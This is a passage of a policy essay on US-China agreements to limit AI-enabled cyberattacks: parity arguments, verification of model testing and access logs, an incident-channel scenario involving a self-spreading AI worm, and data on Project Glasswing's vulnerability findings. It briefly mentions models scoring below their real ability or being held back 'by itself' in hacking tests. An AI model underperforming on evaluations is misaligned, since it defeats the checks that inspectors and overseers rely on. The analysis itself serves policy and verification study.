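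The two systems also differ less when it comes to secret operations. An American court can punish a company for breaking a published rule, but it rarely learns what Cyber Command is doing. American officials pressure companies too. The Pentagon reportedly asked AI developers to allow military use "for all lawful purposes", and it penalised Anthropic for refusing some of those uses. According to Baldoni, a White House memorandum of August 2026 allows vetted American companies to conduct surveillance of foreign criminal organisations if the government approves each operation in writing.

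Unequal enforcement is a fair objection to an agreement that covers only companies, but a much weaker objection to rules about what armed forces do, the kind governments like least.

### Whether arms control needs equals

McGuire also argues that two rivals have never agreed to limit a strategically critical technology unless they were roughly equal or one of them had concluded that it couldn't win. He puts American laboratories six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, and says that China still believes it can overtake them. If he is right, neither country will sign a meaningful limit, because the United States would be giving up its lead and China its chance of taking it.

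The table compares this claim with the strategic arms treaties that he cites and with two treaties among many states.

| Treaty | Balance when states agreed to it | Terms | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States far ahead in warheads | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Only partly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Very unequal | Five states could keep nuclear weapons and other members gave them up | No, but it isn't an agreement between two rivals |
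| SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Rough parity | A freeze on missile numbers and equal caps on missile defences | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Very unequal | The same ban for everyone | No, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union ahead in these missiles but losing the wider competition | Neither side could keep ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Yes |
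| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Rough parity | Equal caps | Yes |

The treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly support McGuire. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he had decided his country could no longer afford the arms race. The 1963 test ban fits McGuire's argument less well. McGuire stresses that both sides had already run many tests, but the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The treaty was acceptable because both could go on testing underground.

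Equality doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last either. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Albertson 2026). All of McGuire's cases also involve the same two countries, so they are weak evidence for a general historical pattern.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that unequal rivals can cooperate to keep a weapon from others. The United States and the Soviet Union both promoted it while the United States had the larger arsenal, because neither wanted more nuclear powers. It placed almost no limits on their own forces. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) classes it with agreements that aim to prevent access to the technology behind a weapon. The AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the strongest attack models from everyone else, similar to what the London scientists proposed in 2026.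 Other countries would resent it, as many resent the nuclear treaty, and model weights are far easier to copy than enriched uranium.

The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against the argument that countries of very different strength won't accept identical limits. But the United States gave up little by joining, because it had already renounced these weapons on its own in 1969. The convention also has no formal inspection process and leaves states to consult one another about suspected violations, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining, which is good evidence for the argument that states would cheat.

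States have accepted limits without parity when the limits fell mainly on others, covered weapons they didn't much want, or left them another way to compete. A general ban on AI cyberattack would meet none of these conditions.

### Extending the lead before negotiating

McGuire's advice to Washington follows from the parity argument. He would tighten export controls until China concludes that it can't catch up, which he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. By his figures, China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so it depends heavily on American chips. He argues that if China were far behind, it would welcome even modest limits on American models, and would comply with an agreement because it would expect the stronger American models to expose any cheating.

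Extending the American lead from eight months to 24 would take at least 16 months, even if Chinese developers made no progress at all. If they needed two months to make the progress American developers had made in one, it would take 32. McGuire says that models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate they would become 16 times as capable in 16 months and 256 times as capable in 32, with no agreement in the meantime.

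Falling behind might also make China less willing to make concessions. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. People who believe that are unlikely to want to repeat Gorbachev's concessions of 1987. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

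The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an older precedent for Salib's worry. The treaty, which the R Street Institute cites as a warning about where talks can lead, allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain. Japan signed but came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. Its withdrawal suggests that a trailing country may accept an unequal limit only for as long as it has to.

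An American government with a two-year lead over China would also have less reason to negotiate. It could still want China's help against criminals and accidents, but it would give up more freedom in return for restraint from a weaker rival.

### Existing law and Lewis's doubts

Governments can also argue that existing rules are enough. Britain took a similar position on proposed additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. The argument is somewhat persuasive for attacks on hospitals, because international law already forbids many of them and a new agreement might only repeat those prohibitions. It is less persuasive for AI agents that spread by themselves or break into systems by accident, because no UN norm specifically addresses them.

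Lewis makes a related argument about AI and biological weapons. He dismisses calls for a new international agreement as out of touch with reality, and asks instead what states need to add to existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention. That makes sense for biological weapons, which a treaty already bans, but states have much less to build on for cyber weapons because no treaty bans them.

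His doubts about negotiation apply more widely. He thinks states must share a sense of danger before negotiations can succeed, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. McGuire makes the same point, noting that the two countries had achieved nothing before the crisis but agreed on a hotline and a test ban within nine months of it. No AI cyberattack has yet frightened leaders in that way.

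Lewis also says that all parties must agree that the risk needs addressing, and in August 2026 he found China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI's dangers seriously. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced a month later weakens his point about China but not about Russia, and agreeing to talk falls far short of accepting a limit.

Lewis's third condition is a small number of participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He considers the UN a poor place to begin and doesn't want companies to take part as equals. This is good advice for a rule about nuclear command systems, which concerns only a few states, but less so for a rule about crime. Gangs can work from any country that doesn't join the agreement, and AI companies hold the records of how people use their models.

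He also warns that China used to propose thresholds in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Either side could use the same tactic in AI negotiations. China might suggest a ceiling on computing power just above its own largest training runs, and the United States might suggest limits that apply only to open-weight models.

Part of his case is specific to biological weapons, which he writes are easy to make but hard to use, and may well infect the attacker. States therefore have little reason to use them, with or without a new agreement. Most cyber operations are much easier to aim, which is why states carry them out constantly and will resist giving them up. Self-spreading agents are the exception because they can harm their makers, as NotPetya harmed Russia, so for them the comparison with biology favours a ban.

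### Dangers that both sides share

Even the sceptics accept that the United States and China face some common threats. McGuire writes that the two countries share an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, though his example is a terrorist with a biological weapon. He doubts this interest guides Chinese policy, which he thinks is driven by fear of falling further behind. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

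China and the United States both have reason to stop criminals from using AI agents to rob banks, but that shared interest is limited because a government may tolerate a gang that attacks only foreigners. The remedies would also burden the two countries unequally. Delaying the release of open-weight models, for example, would most affect Chinese companies, which publish the best ones. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on threats such as cyberattack, leaving out export controls and open-source policy. Leaving these out would make talks easier to start, but the talks would then not address the release of open-weight models, the decision that most affects what criminals can download.

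The case for limits is stronger for nuclear command systems. An agent that breaks into such a system to read messages has much the same access as one preparing to block a launch order. A government that finds the agent during a crisis can't tell whether it is there to spy or to sabotage, and may fear losing the ability to retaliate if it waits. If that government strikes first, its likely target is the country that sent the agent.

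In ordinary espionage, each side gains by spying whether or not the other does, so a promise to stop is unstable. But breaking into a nuclear command system raises the intruder's own risk of being attacked, so each side may prefer to stay out as long as it believes the other is staying out too. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI development in general is the rational choice for each country. That is harder to accept, because AI development brings economic and military gains that breaking into a nuclear command system doesn't.

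Military planners might resist even a rule against cyberattacks on nuclear systems, because some early-warning satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces, and planners would want to keep the option of disrupting them in a conventional war. Each side would also have to tell the other roughly which systems were off limits without handing over a list of targets.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September wouldn't change the balance of AI power or restrain either side's innovation. She calls them confidence-building measures, not arms control. They therefore avoid most of the objections to binding limits, but they don't bind either country. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, President Biden's former national security adviser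 likewise sees no contradiction between keeping the American lead and dealing directly with China on shared dangers.

### What the objections rule out

These governments would almost certainly reject a ban on building or keeping AI attack agents. It would take away intelligence and wartime options that they use now, and a country that cheated could gain a great deal with a few hidden computers. They would reject a ban on espionage with AI for the same reasons. A cap on the general ability of models would also conflict with the competition for AI leadership, since the United States won't give up its lead and China won't agree to stay behind.

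Leading cyber powers have less reason to reject narrower limits on use. If they promised not to break into nuclear command systems, each side would lose some intelligence but reduce a risk that neither can remove alone. Most states would give up even less under a ban on releasing self-spreading agents. Neither limit would freeze anyone's place in the AI race or put American companies at a disadvantage. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) similarly argued in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement was unlikely but that one on the most dangerous risks might be possible.

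A joint delay by the United States and China on publishing the strongest open-weight models would make both countries safer from criminals without affecting their armed forces. But China would give up more, so it would probably want something in return, and the chips it has been asking for are what Washington least wants to sell.

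## Which commitments could be checked

Washington and Beijing each expect the other to cheat, so a commitment is more useful to them if outsiders can detect a breach without the violator's help. The table compares seven commitments on that basis, starting with the easiest to check.

| Commitment | What a breach looks like | Who could see it, and how soon | Secrets that checking exposes | What would escape |
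|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release of self-spreading agents | Copies on computers whose owners never agreed | Victims and security companies, within hours or days; proof of who released it takes months | Few, because the victims hold samples | Agents that a state builds but doesn't release; slow, well-hidden spread |
| Testing before public release | A model comes out without a test | Anyone, on release day, if testers publish a list; a switched model or understated skill, much later or never | Weights, and test tasks that contain working exploits | Models that a developer uses only internally |
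| Identity checks and logging for the strongest models | A stranger gets full access, or records are missing | Test customers, within days; auditors, within months | Customers' data, including unrepaired flaws | Resold accounts, downloaded models, a government's own use |
| Notice of serious incidents | A company or government knows of an incident and keeps quiet | The victim, if it finds the break-in itself, often months later | The victim's weaknesses and details of the developer's system | Incidents that nobody notices or that a state treats as intelligence work |
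| Protection of weights against theft | Weak security, or a stolen copy running elsewhere | Inspectors, before a theft; afterwards, perhaps only the thief | The layout of the developer's defences | Bribed employees, quiet thefts |
| No autonomous attack on nuclear command systems or essential civilian services | An agent attacks without a human decision | A hospital notices disruption within hours, but only the attacker knows whether a person approved it | The target's means of detection, the attacker's orders | Quiet access, and any attack that the attacker says an officer approved |
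| A ceiling on cyber capability | A model above the ceiling exists | Outsiders can test a released model within days; only its owner knows about a hidden one | Weights, exploits and military plans | Secret models, and models that score below their real ability |

The ban on self-spreading agents is the easiest to check because these agents leave copies on computers that the responsible government doesn't control. Even if that government refuses inspections, victims in other countries can keep samples. Establishing who released the agent takes much longer. NotPetya spread in June 2017, but Britain and the United States didn't publicly blame Russia until February 2018.

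A capability ceiling is the hardest commitment to check because a state can breach it entirely inside a laboratory. Attack skill also comes with general coding ability, so inspectors would have to suspect every laboratory with a strong coding model.

The rule on nuclear command and civilian services ranks so low mainly because it covers only "autonomous" attacks. If an AI agent shut off a city's water, the city would notice, but the government behind the attack could say that an officer had approved it, and only that government would have the records. A ban on any attack against water and hospitals, by people or machines, would probably rank second. Even a ban that broad would be hard to check for nuclear command systems, because an intruder can go unnoticed by leaving them working, and a government that finds an intruder has good reason to hide the discovery.

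A commitment to protect model weights is hard to check because an inspector thorough enough to confirm that a laboratory's defences work also learns how to get past them. A government could have its own regulator inspect instead, but a rival government would then have to trust that regulator.

When no incident notice appears, outsiders can't tell whether there was no incident or one went unreported. OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion 29 days before it told Services Australia. Australians know about that delay because the company eventually reported the intrusion. If it hadn't, they might never have heard about the intrusion at all.

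A commitment can be easy to check and still have little value. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds that, among the conditions states might set for relaxing such an agreement, those that are easy to verify generally track the danger less accurately. Testing before release has a similar weakness, because it is much easier to see whether a company held a test than to know whether the result means anything.

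### Whether the tested model is the one in use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could check each other's AI projects if either government might be cheating. Scher and Thiergart want tests to measure the ability they are supposed to measure, and evaluators to be sure they are examining the right model. They also want the developer to keep its weights secret and the evaluator to keep its questions secret.

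Their main tool for the first two aims is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from the chip's operator. The chip uses the model's weights and code to compute a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and signs it with a secret key. An inspector can then compare the hash from the test with the one from the chips that serve customers. If the developer has changed even one weight, the two hashes will almost certainly differ.

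However, requiring the tested and released models to have identical weight hashes is too strict for cyber tests. Developers often change a model between the outside evaluation and the release. Evaluators such as UK AISI also test cyber skill with safeguards off, and if the developer trains refusals into the product, its weights will differ from those of the tested version. The hashes would then differ even if everyone was honest.

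Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure audit trail that records every change, so an inspector could confirm that the product was made from the tested model with only limited changes. That would help, but how much a model has changed poorly predicts how much its attack skill has changed. Moonshot's model, for example, became better at exploiting vulnerabilities during later training.

The hardware may not be good enough either. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's H100 chips offered this protection only for models running on a single chip, and Nvidia hadn't designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. A government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings and could spend as long as it liked attacking them. Scher and Thiergart thought matching models in this way was one to four years off. It could take longer if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair,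 because states would then need new chips.

Even with perfect hardware, a low score on a hacking test would be hard to interpret. A model that repeatedly breaks into a test network has the skill, but one that fails may lack it, may have been given poor tools by the testers, or may have been held back by its developer or by itself. If an agreement delays the release of high-scoring models, developers benefit from low scores. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

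Evaluators could reduce this doubt by training the model further themselves or studying its internal workings, but the developer would have to give a foreign government much more access. Scher and Thiergart propose an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both countries trust to run such experiments and report only the result. Nobody has built one that rival governments would trust. Until someone does, international inspectors could watch the developer's staff carry out the test, though they might learn some of the developer's secrets.

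A simpler check is to repeat the test on the public product after release and compare the scores. This is easiest for models with published weights, which are also the hardest to control. Any government can download the exact model, remove its safeguards and test it for months without showing anyone the questions. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release without having to rely on Z.ai's own results. But testing after the weights are published comes too late for anyone to withdraw the model.

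### Checking who uses a model

Checking rules on access also means verifying that a company applies its safeguards to every customer. Scher and Thiergart say this requires that inspectors know about every running copy of the model and that every copy has the agreed oversight. They think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few heavily guarded data centres and monitor those closely. Protecting the weights against theft would then also be the basis for checking access.

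Inspectors could then check the misuse filters by sampling. The company would declare what its filter decided about each request, and a data centre that both countries trusted would rerun the filter on a random sample of requests. If the company had skipped the filter for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. A small sample is enough to catch carelessness, but it would not catch a company that served its own country's intelligence agency from a separate system and left those requests out of the log.

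No data centre of this kind exists. Both countries would have to trust it with customers' requests, some of which describe flaws that the customers haven't yet repaired. Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that a government gives up fewer secrets when it admits inspectors.

Middlemen also complicate identity checks. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a grey market in which brokers create large numbers of fraudulent accounts and resell access to leading models. The customer a developer has verified may therefore not be the real user. Even an honest customer may run many agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of almost 90 each. An auditor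 who knows the owner's name still needs the logs to see what each agent did, so the logs matter at least as much as the identity check.

States could protect whistleblowers, for example by guaranteeing them asylum, and let international inspectors interview AI developers' staff on neutral ground. Neither method needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think either could be ready within a year. Both methods are also among the few that could expose a hidden customer or a switched model, because someone on the staff would usually know about it.

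### Combining developers' records with observed attacks

Developers see misuse from one end and victims see it from the other. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings together governments, companies and campaigners, published its white paper in July 2026 to connect the two. It distinguishes three groups with different views of an attack:

- AI developers see the requests that attackers send to a model, but seldom learn whether the attack succeeded.
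- Network security companies see hostile traffic between machines, but not the requests, so they can't establish on their own that an attacker used AI.
- Companies that protect individual devices see which programs run and which files an intruder touches, but usually can't link them to a model either.

In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could read the instructions that the spies gave Claude, but a company that knew only its own network would have seen scans and stolen passwords that human hackers could equally have used. Combining the two sets of records could help show that an attack used AI. Matching them requires accurate times and a shared identifier, such as an internet address. In practice, AI developers and the companies attacked keep records in different formats, on different timescales and under different laws.

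The Paris Peace Forum proposes to bring these groups together in a network called INTAiC, which would publish an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index. It would draw on five kinds of data:

- developers' figures on attempts to bypass safeguards and on automated abuse of accounts;
- the behaviour of malicious software and the success rates of phishing campaigns;
- forecasts of which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, and the time between a patch and an exploit;
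- prices and availability of AI hacking tools on criminal markets;
- anonymised reports of harm from critical infrastructure, hospitals, charities and local governments.

Participants would contribute what they already publish or choose to share, and would keep control of their data. The Forum wants to measure how much AI adds to attackers' abilities and how much harm results. These measurements would be useful evidence for an agreement on access. For instance, the index might show whether criminals moved from monitored services to downloaded models after governments tightened identity checks.

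The project would be much less useful for catching a violator. The white paper describes it as a "periodic synthesis" rather than a real-time exchange, and in the fastest intrusions the paper cites, attackers took a median of 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that had broken an agreement could leave out the embarrassing figures.

The project also needs several things that didn't exist when the Forum wrote. The most basic is an agreed standard for labelling an incident as AI-related. Without one, a developer might count every suspicious request while a hospital counted only attacks in which investigators found that a model was involved, and nobody could sensibly add their figures together. The groups would also need a shared format for records and legal permission to exchange them. The Forum wants members from far more countries.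 Chinese developers would matter most, because without them the index would have little data on some of the world's most widely available strong models.

Even perfect data-sharing wouldn't show whether AI made a particular attack worse. An investigator can find a well-written phishing message and still not know whether the criminal could have written it without AI. The Forum accepts this and expects to learn more from trends than from single cases.

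### Downloaded models and secret military systems

Two kinds of system escape almost all of these checks. The more important kind, at least for crime, is models that people download and run on their own machines. According to the Paris Peace Forum, malicious activity is moving towards open-weight models, whose developers can see almost nothing of how people use them after release. The sampling scheme also fails for these models because it depends on knowing where every copy is. Network and device companies can still observe the resulting attacks but may not be able to tell that a model was involved.

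For open-weight models, states could verify that a company tested a model and waited an agreed number of months before publishing it. After publication, they could verify something about its use only if an attack became visible.

Secret military systems are the larger gap for an agreement between rival powers. A cyber unit can train a published model further on its own exploits and test it on a private network without buying from a monitored company or needing a huge data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect that outsiders could often recognise powerful AI from its effects on an economy or a battlefield, but say its use in cyber operations may be hard to detect.

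The remaining sources of evidence are insiders and espionage. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had run for years, and a government is unlikely to offer its own military hackers safe passage to talk to foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also mention stealing a rival's model through cyber espionage and testing it. This might work, but it would mean breaking into computers to enforce an agreement against AI-enabled break-ins.

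### Following a suspected worm to the incident channel

A suspected breach of the commitment at the top of the table can still be difficult to investigate. Suppose security software at a hospital in Ohio detects a program copying itself to other machines. Within a day, the software's maker finds the same program in nine countries. This is good evidence of a worm, but not yet of an AI agent. If the agent resembles the Toronto worm, most infected machines hold only a small program that sends queries to a model running elsewhere.

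A network company traces those questions to a hijacked workstation with a powerful graphics processor. Investigators find the agent's instructions there, along with model weights identical to those of a published Chinese model. They now know that an AI agent is spreading and who made its model, but not who released the agent, because anyone could have downloaded the weights.

Over the next two days they look for other clues. The agent uses a flaw that nobody had reported. Investigators once took this as a sign of a rich sponsor, but it is weaker evidence now because an agent may find such flaws by itself. The earliest known infection is on a rented server in China, which an attacker from anywhere could have hijacked. The agent also avoids computers set to Chinese, which the Chinese military, Chinese criminals, or someone trying to frame China might want.

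A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much this last clue should change the estimate of who was responsible. Suppose American officials had put the chance that the Chinese state was responsible at 30%, criminals at 50%, and an accident or another state at 20%. Suppose also that the chance of the agent avoiding Chinese computers was 50% if the Chinese state was responsible, 20% if criminals were, and 10% otherwise. Multiplying each pair gives 15%, 10% and 2%, which add up to 27%. The clue therefore raises the chance that the Chinese state was responsible from 30% to 15/27, or about 56%. That would be enough to justify asking a question, but far too low to justify retaliation.

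The United States could send that question over the AI incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September. Nobody has published the channel's procedures, but Elmgren and Koh propose a design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Civilian officials with technical support would exchange facts about urgent incidents, such as malfunctions and criminal misuse, while attacks clearly attributable to a state would be handled outside the channel. In this case the Americans don't yet know whether a state is responsible, so they should describe what they have found without making an accusation.

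In a sensible message, the Americans would give the hashes of the agent's files, the time of the first known infection, the kinds of organisation affected and the address of the server in China. They would ask whether any Chinese developer had lost control of such an agent, whether Chinese networks were infected, and whether the authorities could disconnect the server. Under UN norm (h), states are already expected to respond to appropriate requests like the last one. The Americans would probably leave out anything their intelligence agencies had learned by breaking into Chinese networks, even if it was their best evidence.

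The military telephone line between the United States and China needs 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. In 48 hours, a worm spreading at WannaCry's early pace could in theory double 40 times, so it would run out of vulnerable machines long before anyone spoke. An agent that took days to double would leave time for several exchanges. A faster line would not help if nobody answered. The presidential telephone link dates from 1998, according to War on the Rocks, but calls went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

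If a Chinese laboratory had lost control of the agent, China's reply might include a way to stop it, which would be more useful than deciding who was to blame. The Americans would learn little from a denial, since a guilty government would send one too. China's next actions would be better evidence. If the server went offline within hours and Chinese investigators shared its records, the Americans could consider state involvement slightly less likely, though a guilty government might also cooperate to hide its role. Silence would also be ambiguous, because the officials on duty might be waiting for permission to speak.

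Both governments would have to decide in advance which incidents call for a message and what the recipient should do. Christopher LaRoche warns, in an article that EconoTimes summarises, that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend agreed definitions, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. In the review, the two sides could compare records from the rented server with those from the earliest victims, and perhaps find out who had paid for the server. If the records pointed to a Chinese military unit, China would have little reason to share them, and the United States would have to build its case from other countries' evidence, as governments did after NotPetya.

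## The case for defence in place of arms control

Even the commitments that are easiest to check would not cover models that criminals download or agents that armies build in secret. Some people conclude that governments should focus less on attackers' tools and more on making computers harder to break into and quicker to restore.

### The argument and its supporters

The argument runs as follows:

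1. Governments can't enforce a limit on what AI systems are able to do.
2. The ability to attack will spread anyway, mostly through open-weight models.
3. The same models help defenders find and repair flaws.
4. So governments should put their effort into secure software, fast repair and recovery after attacks.

Few people want defence to replace arms control entirely. Dubber and Lazar reject a ban on military cyber agents and prefer defence, but they also want states to keep such agents from spreading. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, take a similar position in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026). They think limits on access and exports may buy time but probably won't be "comprehensive or durable", so long-term security will depend more on resilience. IAPS, the think tank that published *Scaling Securely*, promotes "differential access", which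 means using access to AI to tilt the balance towards defenders. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted stronger defences alongside a legal compact.

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The signatories asked every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as an emergency, security companies to test defences continuously against the strongest models, governments to pay for defence where hospitals and water utilities can't, and AI developers to provide access, funding and training. They neither requested nor opposed limits on AI, set no deadlines and pledged no money. Many of them sell the tools they recommend. Their advice may still be good, but such companies are unlikely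 to propose restrictions on their own products.

The first two premises are arguments against limits on capability, but they do little to weaken the case for limits on use. A government can promise not to release a self-spreading agent even if every other government could build one. Even if defence is worth the effort, that is a reason to pursue it *in place of* arms control only if agreements take something away from defence. There is little sign that they do, since negotiating a treaty takes up the time of diplomats, not of the engineers who write patches.

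### What Project Glasswing found and what got repaired

There is good evidence that AI helps defenders, much of it from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first month, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

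The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders can't check this, and they don't know what share of the flaws the partners repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without the fixes appearing in the public count.

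The open-source results are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes them. The May figures come from its first update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
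| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number of reports waiting for a patch tripled.

Critics describe the results more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. KIberblick explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas 629 includes every fix that maintainers released, whether or not they answered the report. On that broader count, the total in September was 421, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. So maintainers patched about 208 more in two months. That is far better than 15, but Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same period. (VulnCheck sells vulnerability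 data, so it isn't a disinterested party either.)

Some of the reports were also wrong. Outside security firms examined only about a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those they examined, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 that were public, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine, by VulnCheck's count. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought something was "fishy" about the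 early data and objected to Anthropic's withholding the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

False reports also lower the measured repair rate, because nobody can patch a flaw that doesn't exist. The 12% is therefore probably an underestimate for real flaws, though it's hard to say by how much.

Too few people are available to patch the flaws being found. In the spring, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By contrast, companies using a public Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. Careful checking seems to get more of the reported flaws fixed, but it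 limits how many anyone can report.

### The repair window

A patch protects a computer only after the owner installs it. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days. The share still exposed t days after the patch comes out is 0.5^(t/30). If attackers need 30 days to develop an exploit, half of the computers are still exposed when it appears. If they need one day, about 98% are.

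| Time for owners to patch half the machines | Exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | 7 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 30 days | 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 90 days | 79% | 95% | 99% |

The slowest row may be closest to ordinary practice. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine. The formula is a simplification, because some machines update themselves overnight and others never do.

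These percentages depend only on the ratio between the time an exploit takes to appear and the time owners take to patch. If AI makes exploits appear 30 times sooner, owners would have to patch 30 times faster to keep the exposed share the same. This discouraging comparison is the relevant one for a fast worm, which attacks everyone at once.

Against criminals who work through victims one at a time, the length of time machines stay exposed after the exploit appears matters more. If owners patch half the remaining machines every 30 days, the average exposure per machine is about 22 days when the exploit takes 30 days to appear, and roughly doubles to 42 days when it takes one. Patching half every 15 days would bring that average back down to about 21 days. Faster patching is therefore well worth paying for even if defenders don't match attackers' speed.

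Finding flaws faster helps defenders less when they can't repair them as quickly. For example, a software company might be able to repair 100 flaws a month and receive 60 reports. If AI triples the reports to 180, the company repairs 100 flaws a month instead of 60, which is an improvement, but its backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 960 after a year. While only the company's own tools can find those flaws, the backlog does little harm unless somebody steals it. But open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months, and once they do, attackers can find the same flaws themselves. The company can reduce the danger by repairing the worst flaws first, but this requires severity ratings it can trust, and Claude's are evidently too high.

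The custom for publishing flaws also depends on how quickly machines are patched. According to Anthropic, people who find a flaw usually publish it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Forty-five days after a patch, 35% of machines are still exposed at the 30-day rate and 71% at the 90-day rate. A longer wait would protect owners who patch slowly from attackers who rely on published details, but not from those who can work out the flaw from the patch.

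AI can speed up the repair of vulnerabilities as well as their discovery, as DARPA's contest showed. But maintainers still have to review the patches, and some patches written by AI have introduced new risks, according to 1Password and Veracode, two security companies cited by The Hacker News. System owners then have to test more updates than before. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, included over five times as many patches as usual.

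### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated frameworks designed for security testing with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. According to CyberScoop's report on the same warning, the agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

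This strongly supports the defence-first argument, since it means most victims could have protected themselves without any treaty. The argument is a little weaker, though, because agencies have recommended the same precautions for decades and many organisations still haven't taken them. The summary of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap", and the agency expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

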